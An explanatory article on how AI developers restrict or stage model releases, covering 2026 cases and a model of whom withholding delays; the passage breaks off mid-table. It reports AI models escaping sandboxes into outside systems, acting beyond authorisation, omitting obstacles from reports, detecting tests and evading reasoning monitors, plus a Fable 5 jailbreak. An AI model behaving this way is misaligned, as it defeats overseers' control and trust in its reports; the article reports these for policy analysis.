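# Withholding AI models from the market: staged release and pledges not to deploy

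## What does it mean to hold back an AI model?

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which computers adjust them, often for weeks or months, until the model does well at tasks such as writing text or programming. Anyone who has the file and powerful enough hardware can run the model. When training ends, the developer has to decide who gets the file, who gets only the model's answers, and who gets nothing. Holding a model back means giving some people less access than they would ordinarily have had, either temporarily or permanently.

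In the years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, releasing a model mostly meant opening it to everyone. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) reports that this changed in 2026, and that developers now tend to give their most capable models first to people they trust, and to everyone else later or perhaps never. The article compares this to the phased trials that medicines go through before reaching patients, and to the sale of weapons to authorised buyers.

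### Not training, not using, not selling, not publishing

A developer can decline to train a model at all. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). A training pause prevents new models from being created but doesn't directly affect existing ones. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had already built, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The same news stories covered both decisions, but OpenAI could have made either one without the other.

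Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, for instance to write code or run experiments. A model withheld from customers may still be used this way every day. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* summarises a November 2026 Axios report, based on more than two dozen people, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to continue training new ones at all. According to unwire.hk, staff were also discussing a middle option, in which the companies would open their strongest models only for particular purposes such as scientific and mathematical research. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

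A company that withholds a model, in the usual sense of not selling it, can still let outsiders benefit from it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its developer, DeepMind, at first gave biologists the model's predictions about COVID-19 but no way to query the model themselves.

Keeping the weights private is ordinary commercial practice. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both on general sale when *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) compared them with two models whose weights anyone could download. Customers could send requests to GPT-4 and Claude, through the developer or another company, but could not download the weights. So when people complain that a company "won't release" its model, they may be talking about the weights of a product that anyone can buy. Developers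 can also publish or withhold other parts of a model. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) divides a model into datasets, code and weights, each of which a developer can open to a different degree. Microsoft researchers, for example, published the weights of a chatbot called DialoGPT but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text, because the chatbot's replies were often offensive. Shevlane thinks this achieved little, since users could find substitute code online.

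### The steps from secrecy to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options in six levels, using systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. The levels are fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through an API (an application programming interface, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but their risks are harder for the developer to control. Staged release fits the list a little awkwardly because it is a way of moving between the other levels. Solaiman also treats who gets access, which she calls gating, as a separate choice from the technical arrangement. For the models of 2026, it is convenient to combine the two and count five steps.

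The first is internal use, where the developer can log everything its staff do with the model and shut it down at will. Nobody else can study it, and Solaiman notes that at the extreme only a select group inside the company knows it exists. Theft would undo this control, because a developer cannot decommission a model whose weights have leaked (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*).

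Outside testers, such as academic researchers, hired auditors or government agencies, come next. According to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 setting up a voluntary scheme under which developers offer certain models to the US government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. A developer can watch what testers do and close their accounts, but it cannot take back what they have learned. It can also let them study a model without giving them direct access. In an arrangement Shevlane describes, a researcher sends in an analysis tool, the developer runs it on the model, and the researcher receives only the results.

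A limited preview opens the model to a small group of users, chosen by the developer or by a government, before any wider release. Google released Gemini 4 Argon first to selected cybersecurity workers and planned to offer it to paying customers after further safety tests. Gipiškis and colleagues write that if the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can update or withdraw every copy with little disruption, and that a flaw does less damage because fewer people are using the system. Solaiman warns that approved users can share passwords or screens with people outside the group, and that restricting access works badly for models that people download.

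At general availability, any paying customer or member of the public can use the model, usually through hosted access, meaning it runs on the developer's servers. The developer can still identify users, cap the number of requests and block people who break the rules. But it has much more traffic to watch, and Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues note that customers who may fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) can override its safety measures even when the weights stay private. The developer can also still withdraw the model, as Anthropic did when it disabled its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users after a US export control order of 12 June 2026. Customers keep any answers they have saved, however, and a rival can train an imitation on them.

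The last step is to release open weights, which means anyone can download the model's parameters and nobody can recall them. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies. Users can strip out safety features, and licences that forbid certain uses are hard to enforce. Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, delayed an open-weight model in July 2025 for more safety tests because the weights could not be recalled once released. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues estimate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes at least $200,000 worth of chips, even at reduced numerical precision. That cost keeps some people out, but Meta does not control who can run the model. A fully open system also includes the training data and code.

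A developer thus loses the most control in moving from hosted access to open weights, and Shevlane's idea of structured access explains why. A model is both a tool and information that people can copy and pass on. Structured access means letting people use the tool through a controlled, arm's-length interaction without giving them the information. It needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, and the developer can build them into the software or into procedures such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing those limits by altering the model or building their own version. Shevlane's main example is OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through an API. OpenAI allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case.

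Shevlane contrasts structured access with selective disclosure, where the developer publishes some information and keeps the rest. He counts GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as selective disclosure because OpenAI released smaller versions first and could not stop people from modifying them. The smaller models were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. He argues that no amount of disclosed "how to" knowledge lets users do only good things, because people know either too little to use the technology or enough to use it as they please. He concedes that structured access concentrates power in the developer's hands, and suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access instead.

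### What would end the holding back

Two models can be at the same step for quite different reasons, and the most useful way to distinguish those reasons is to ask what would have to happen for access to widen.

In a staged release, the developer makes a model available in planned steps, with time between them to study the effects. The steps can be divided by model size, group of users or feature. The restrictions end with the last step, unless something goes wrong before then. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.

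A non-deployment pledge is a public promise not to release a model or product until a stated condition is met. The condition may be a goal, as with Safe Superintelligence, which was founded in 2024 and announced at the outset that it would sell nothing until its first product, a safe superintelligence, was ready. The condition may also be a safety threshold. Promises of this kind are often part of a frontier safety policy, a developer's published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards or limits on release. Some policies contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax its own rule if a rival does not follow a similar one.

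A withholding decision is a one-off choice not to release a particular finished model, with or without an earlier pledge. It lasts until the developer changes its mind, which may never happen. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing the large increase in its capabilities. A developer may still say what it would need before a release. Anthropic said it needed better safeguards before it could offer models of that class at scale, in a passage Willison quotes on his weblog. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in June the company publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with such safeguards. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview itself restricted even after making similar capabilities public.

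When a government requests or orders a delay, officials decide when it ends, or at least share in the decision. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, then released it to the public in July 2026 after the Trump administration approved. A developer may refuse a request, at some political risk, but the export control order that Anthropic received in June was legally binding.

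These kinds overlap. GPT-5.6 was both a requested delay and a staged release, because general availability was planned to follow within weeks. Gemini 4 Argon also had a planned next step, but it depended on test results.

### Why a developer might hold back

Giving defenders time matters most in cybersecurity, where the same model can find weaknesses for people who repair software and people who attack it. A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders have a model before the public does. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with certain companies for this purpose, according to Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026). The window closes when attackers obtain a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives them roughly the same capability. Axios reported at the time that Anthropic's Logan Graham expected other companies to release comparable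 models within six to 18 months.

Observers suspect that developers hold back models for publicity, a motive developers do not claim. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that his colleagues' fear of AI killing everyone was "not a marketing stunt", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He was speaking of warnings in general, not of any one withheld model. Holding back can also work as a costly signal, an action that shows intent because it would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it.

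| Reason | What the developer wants | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | To keep a harmful capability from people who would use it | OpenAI feared that an open GPT-3 would help to mass-produce disinformation, Shevlane writes |
| Unreliable behaviour | To avoid shipping a model that oversteps its instructions | OpenAI cited the risk of unauthorised behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra, Associated Press reports |
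| Time for defenders | To let chosen organisations repair weaknesses first | Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with companies to strengthen their defences, Semafor reports |
| Secrecy from rivals | To stop others from copying a model or its methods | OpenAI broke up a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, Xataka reports |
| Scarce computing power | To serve no more users than the available chips allow | Wider access adds to the demand for computing power, Solaiman and colleagues note |
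| Publicity | To impress customers, investors or officials with a model's strength | Coxon denied that warnings of catastrophe were marketing, Axios reports |

A developer can have several reasons for one decision. Shevlane writes that both commercial factors and the fear of misuse shaped the rules for GPT-3, and Solaiman lists competition, intellectual property and misuse as reasons developers withhold training code and technical papers. Of the six motives, scarce computing power has the weakest support. It is plausible because wider access needs more chips, but that does not establish that a particular developer acted on it.

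## Which models have been held back, and for how long?

Most of the well-known cases date from 2026, and most lasted weeks rather than months. Only OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, kept the public waiting more than about nine weeks. Two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, never went on general sale, because their developers replaced them first.

The durations here run from the day a restriction became public to the day ordinary customers could use the model or a close successor. They do not measure how much the restriction delayed the release. Developers rarely announce a release date until they are sure of it, so a company that says it is delaying a model for a month may have needed that month anyway.

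### The early cases: GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI trained GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, in four sizes. In February 2019 it published the smallest, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the three larger ones from everyone except a few research partners. According to OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. Larger models tended to write more reliably, which would have made them more useful for these purposes. OpenAI released the version with 355 million parameters in May, the one with 774 million in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November, nine months after the first.

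OpenAI used the time to study the models and gave four partner organisations access to study them too. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's text. They gave three sizes of the model the opening of a real *New York Times* article, had each write 20 continuations, and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75%, about the same as the real newspaper.

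Hand-picking articles makes a model look better than it is, so Kreps and McCain ran a follow-up in which a script screened out obvious glitches and nobody chose the best articles. The two largest versions differed less in persuasiveness than the 355-million and 774-million versions did, and the difference between the two largest showed mainly in the best articles rather than in the average. Readers who noticed errors often excused them because the story sounded plausible. So when OpenAI released the 774-million version in August, it had already made public most of the persuasiveness gained from larger sizes.

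Detection was a harder problem. OpenAI built a simple program that used the words and word pairs in a text to classify it as written by a person or by GPT-2. The program was right 88% of the time for the smallest version of GPT-2 but only 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy rose to 97% for the smallest and 93% for the largest when OpenAI limited GPT-2 to the 40 most likely candidates for each word, a common setting that makes the text more predictable. A stronger detector, built from another language model called RoBERTa, caught about 95% of the largest version's text. But someone trying to avoid detection could change the settings or train GPT-2 further. In one test, training it on Amazon reviews cut a detector's accuracy to 76%. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that they could not say much about how well automated detection would work in the short run.

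OpenAI also watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but almost no explicit plans and no sign of anyone writing the code, and the talk had declined by mid-May. The forums are good evidence about amateurs but poor evidence about states and skilled criminals, who do not plan in public, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge. The model was still capable of harm. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, another of the partners, trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that it picked up each ideology fairly quickly.

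Meanwhile, students had reproduced the model. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, made his own version and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI accepted that secrecy would no longer work, because it had already described the method and motivated people could repeat it.

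Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. The company's best defence is that it never claimed to know how large the danger was. Its first announcement said that GPT-2 might make disinformation cheaper, but that OpenAI was unsure how to characterise the risk. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi describes GPT-2 as harmless in hindsight but considers the worry reasonable at the time. OpenAI itself believed, however, that press coverage of the launch had caused much of the talk about misuse it later found on the forums.

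Stability AI restricted its image generator, Stable Diffusion, for a much shorter time. On 10 August 2022 it announced that it was giving the weights only to researchers, and on 22 August, 12 days later, it published them for everyone. The weights had leaked before then, but the company was already preparing the public release, so the leak widened access only a little earlier than planned.

### Claude Mythos Preview

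The next prominent case was Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Anthropic's staff started using an early version on 24 February, after the company had spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems. It had not done this for any earlier model. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity work. The partners included Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, according to ITPro.

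Anthropic's stated reason for holding back Mythos Preview was that, in tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. In the system card, which reports a new model's test results, Anthropic explained that the same skill would help attackers if anyone could use the model. The case for caution was therefore stronger than it had been for GPT-2. As thezvi points out, OpenAI in 2019 did not know what its model might do, whereas Anthropic had seen working attacks.

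Anthropic's frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold the model, as the company states in a footnote to the system card. Under the policy, Anthropic had judged the model's catastrophic risk to be low, and it expected the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons to stay low even if it put the model on general sale. Someone reading only the policy would have had no reason to expect the company's decision.

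The restriction lasted 63 days, until Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June. Filters made this possible by passing requests about certain topics in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic sold Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of those safeguards, only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Axios reports that Anthropic had no clear timeline for offering Mythos 5 more widely.

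The public therefore got most of the model's abilities, while Anthropic continued to withhold the dangerous ones. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that the filters would also send some legitimate scientific and security work to the weaker model. The underlying skill remained, so the safety of selling Fable 5 depended on whether the filters worked. In one recent test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had already disclosed.

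### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country and including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

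The government's letter cited national security and gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believed somebody had shown officials a way to get past the model's safeguards (a jailbreak), which consisted essentially of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities.

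Anthropic made two arguments against the order. The first was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, since other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without one. The second was that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, because narrow jailbreaks work on every model in the industry. Before launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The second argument is strong if officials knew only about this one technique, but the government never published its evidence, so nobody outside can tell whether officials knew of others.

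The suspension ended in two steps. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 remained unavailable, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5 was the more dangerous version, but it came back first because the government trusted its users. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

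Reports differ on why the US lifted the export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* credits a single new filter, which blocks a technique that Amazon researchers had flagged. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the filter along with the other safeguards. ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reports that the filter stops the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead cited Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not meet these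 commitments.

Both accounts can be true. But a filter against one technique does little to stop the next, and Anthropic itself had said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably out of reach for any developer. The promises probably mattered at least as much as the filter.

### GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still off, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. The request became public on 25 June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested it.

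OpenAI agreed reluctantly. Sam Altman told staff in a memo that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach and that he hoped to release the model a couple of weeks later. OpenAI complained publicly that such a process "keeps the best tools" from the people who need them (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

Altman's estimate was accurate. The White House cleared the model after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, and OpenAI put all three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) on general release on 9 July, 14 days after the request became known. The effect of the delay is unclear. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 had several layers of safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, but it may well have built them before the government's request. Neither side announced that officials had found a fault that OpenAI then fixed.

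Officials were also under pressure to allow the model's release. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argued that holding back American models would hurt the country in its race with China. Around the same time, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American ones on cybersecurity. There is no direct evidence that these findings contributed to the clearance, and Holmberg mentions only the tests and talks as grounds for it. The findings would still have been a good reason to stop waiting, since the delay could no longer deny attackers much.

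### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next delay was its own decision. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI postponed giving anyone outside the company access until it had done more tests and built better safeguards. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* notes that the framework required the slowdown. Anthropic, by contrast, withheld Mythos Preview although its policy allowed a release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration about Astra voluntarily.

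In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its advanced training for two weeks afterwards, including part of Astra's. It also held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August.

Further testing confirmed the suspicion. A model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems with no human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it assembled 20 serious flaws that had come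 to light more recently in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol had, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it take over a computer through a well-protected browser when the browser opened a single file.

OpenAI published this on 1 September and began to release Astra two days later. It had become both surer that the model was dangerous and more willing to sell it, which makes sense only if the safeguards had improved enough. As evidence that they had, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test imitated the Hugging Face incident by giving a model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so 56% of the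 time, and Astra never did. At launch, OpenAI gave figures of 48% and 0% for a similar test.

These results are impressive, but OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided what results were good enough. At a refusal rate of 91.5%, the model also failed to refuse roughly one forbidden request in twelve, and OpenAI relied on other safeguards, such as monitoring, to catch those.

The public waited 27 days from the August announcement. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that a limited set of organisations got access first and that paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days. As with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the restriction then narrowed from the whole model to one feature. The version customers received refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, which OpenAI kept for a small group of testers and planned to extend later to more defenders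 through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September, less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. The problem this time was how the model behaved when an ordinary user gave it work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

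Jain described a trade-off behind the first of these faults. People want a model to keep going when it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to give up than earlier models. But a more persistent model may also bypass a barrier that somebody put there on purpose. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions and reached government websites without authorisation.

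Reporters disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed the model or dropped it. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* describes a delay, whereas CBS News wrote that OpenAI had chosen not to release it. In practice OpenAI skipped the model. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later, on 17 November, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the new model's predecessor. The decision applied only to the larger model, and OpenAI did sell the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol.

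The evidence is mixed on whether GPT-6.2 Astra corrected the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. In the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how far a model does what people intend. GPT-6 Astra had done well at staying within its authorised scope, so on that point the new model seems to have returned to a level that OpenAI had accepted before.

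However, the new models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" to users than GPT-6 Astra was. This sounds much like Jain's second complaint, but OpenAI released the model anyway. It compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra rather than with the one it had withheld, so outsiders cannot tell whether the problem had lessened since September or OpenAI had decided to accept it.

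Other results in the card make the good scores harder to trust. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi argues that tests tend to become more misleading as models improve, so a merely similar score means OpenAI is losing ground. OpenAI expanded its monitoring for unauthorised actions, and planned at launch to relax the model's cybersecurity refusals only for a small, separately approved group. Extra monitoring may well justify selling a less reliable model, but it doesn't make the model reliable.

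OpenAI's announcement to customers, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, opens with better results at work and a price 20% below GPT-6 Astra's.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and limited it to members of its Fairwind programme, which is for governments and trusted partners that need strong cybersecurity tools. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google vets each organisation, admits only approved teams and forbids them to resell or share their access. Google said it wanted to keep testing before a wider release. It named the customers who would get access next but gave no date.

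After a wait of about two weeks, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and subscribers to its paid AI plans in mid-October, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Free Gemini users still had no access, though that looks like ordinary pricing rather than caution. The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reports that vetted defenders in the Fairwind programme get a version with specialised cybersecurity abilities, and that Google planned to admit hundreds more organisations.

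Google may have finished its tests and found nothing wrong. It also had commercial reasons to hurry, because it was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. It had recently given up on Gemini 3.5 Pro, and Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* describes Argon as what Google released in its place. A two-week wait, with the next group of customers named beforehand, fits a marketing schedule as well as it fits a planned staged release in which nothing went wrong.

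### Why the delays ended

Waiting for better safeguards is the most convincing explanation for two of the delays. In June Anthropic released Fable 5 with the kind of safeguards it had said in April that it needed, and OpenAI did much the same with GPT-6 Astra. In both cases the main evidence that the safeguards were good enough came from the company that wanted to sell the model. Better safeguards also partly explain why the suspension of Fable 5 ended, since a new filter helped to end it, but so did a set of promises to the government.

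No developer has clearly ended a delay because rivals caught up. The closest case is GPT-2. OpenAI released the largest version after students had published a similar model, but it also cited the lack of visible misuse and the benefits people were already getting from the smaller versions. GPT-5.6 reached a level similar to Mythos Preview's within three months, but Anthropic released Fable 5 about two weeks before the government's request revealed how capable GPT-5.6 was. Anthropic may have seen competition coming, which would have given it a motive to find its safeguards sufficient. That is speculation, and later tests of whether rivals matched Mythos Preview don't show what Anthropic was thinking in June.

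Outsiders cannot determine the reason in the cases of GPT-5.6, GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model was tested, and then it or its successor went on sale. Neither the developers nor the government published in advance what result would have led to a longer wait, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests decided the timing.

| What was withheld | Who had access meanwhile | Restriction began | Restriction ended | Length | What ended it |
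|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | Research partners | February 2019 | November 2019 | About nine months | Little visible misuse, known benefits, and replication by students |
| Stable Diffusion's weights | Researchers | 10 August 2022 | 22 August 2022 | 12 days | The developer's own public release, after an earlier leak |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing partners | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026, with Fable 5 | 63 days | New filters; the original model never went on general sale |
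| Fable 5 | Nobody outside Anthropic | 12 June 2026 | 30 June 2026; access returned 1 July | 18 days | A new filter and promises to the government |
| Mythos 5 | Nobody outside Anthropic until 26 June | 12 June 2026 | 26 June 2026 for a small group; controls lifted 30 June | 14 to 18 days | Government clearance |
| GPT-5.6 | Partners approved by the government | 25 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 14 days | Government clearance, on unpublished grounds |
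| GPT-6 Astra | Nobody outside OpenAI at the start | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026, when rollout began | 27 days | New safeguards; advanced cybersecurity features stayed restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No public access | 28 September 2026 | 17 November 2026, with GPT-6.2 Astra | 50 days | Replacement by a successor |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Fairwind members | 30 September 2026 | Mid-October 2026 | About two weeks | Unclear; Google had planned a wider release after tests |

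## Does holding a model back slow the people it is meant to stop?

Holding a model back slows only people who have no other way to get something about as good. A well-funded spy agency may be able to steal the weights, train an imitation on the model's answers, or use a foreign company's model soon after it comes out. A small hospital trying to protect its network has fewer options. Restricting a dangerous model may therefore delay the attackers the developer worries about, or mostly delay their targets.

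In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe listed the factors that decide whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Two of them were whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can absorb it and put a fix in place. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns these two factors into rates and works out what follows from them.

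### Three groups and four policies

Commey starts with a developer that already has an AI model useful for both attack and defence. He divides everyone else into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for a substitute when the developer denies them access. Opportunistic misusers mostly lack those means. They act when access is cheap and easy, so public release increases their number. Defenders are the many companies, public bodies and software maintainers that could use the model to protect themselves. They can look for substitutes too, but many lack the money or the skills.

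Each of the two searching groups finds a substitute at a rate written λ (lambda). A rate of 2 a year means an average wait of six months. If a group has several routes, such as theft, imitation and a rival's release, its overall rate is the sum of the rates for each route. In the main example, sophisticated adversaries have a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders have a rate of 0.70, which means average waits of nearly 13 months and about 17 months. The rates stay constant, so a group that has searched for a year without success can expect to wait as long as one that has just started.

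The developer can do one of four things:

- keep the model on its own servers for approved users, with no plan to widen access
- give it to selected defenders first, then publish the weights with safeguards
- publish the weights immediately, with safeguards
- publish the weights immediately, with almost no safeguards.

Sophisticated users can remove the safeguards from open weights, but Commey assumes that safeguards still deter many casual misusers. He scores each policy by adding up the benefits people get from access and subtracting the harm from attacks. Later benefits and harms count for less. He also subtracts a one-time penalty for publishing weights, because nobody can recall them.

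### What follows if adversaries are faster

The main result is that restricting a capability gives adversaries more discounted time with it than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. Someone who finds a substitute keeps it from then on. If a group finds substitutes at rate λ (lambda) and the discount rate is ρ (rho), its discounted time with the capability is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)), which rises as λ rises. In the main example, where ρ is 0.35 a year, adversaries have the capability for 73% of the discounted future and defenders for 67%.

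Whoever searches faster has the capability for longer. This result is nearly obvious, and Commey calls his formulas elementary. They are useful because people who defend a restriction often say it "buys time" without saying for whom.

A second formula gives the amount that release would add to each group's chance of access. In the example, after a year of restriction, adversaries have a 61% chance of having a substitute and defenders have a 50% chance. Releasing the weights at the start would have given both groups certain access, adding 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. Defenders would have gained more because they are slower to get a substitute.

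The calculation doesn't justify releasing the model, partly because it leaves out opportunistic misusers. They have hardly any substitutes, so release gives them almost the full capability. Adversaries may also get more out of the same model than defenders do. Commey gives a case in which adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders. Release then adds slightly more to adversaries' expected capability than to defenders', 0.68 units against 0.61. The one-off harm from publishing weights is another reason against release.

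Adversaries may not find substitutes faster than defenders do. If defenders find them at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, then after a year, release adds about 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders. This could happen if, for example, the defenders were large banks with their own AI contracts and the adversaries a poorly funded gang.

Commey can show that, with everything else fixed, release always looks better compared with permanent restriction when adversaries obtain substitutes faster. But there may be no rate at which the ranking flips. If casual misuse is bad enough, restriction is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries obtain substitutes. Even when a hostile state already has an equivalent model, restriction can be justified by the other people it keeps out, though it then disadvantages defenders without setting back the state.

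He puts in numbers to rank all four policies. The table gives each policy's score in his main example, in arbitrary units where higher is better, and the share of 2,048 other combinations of inputs in which it came first.

| Policy | Score in the main example | Came first in |
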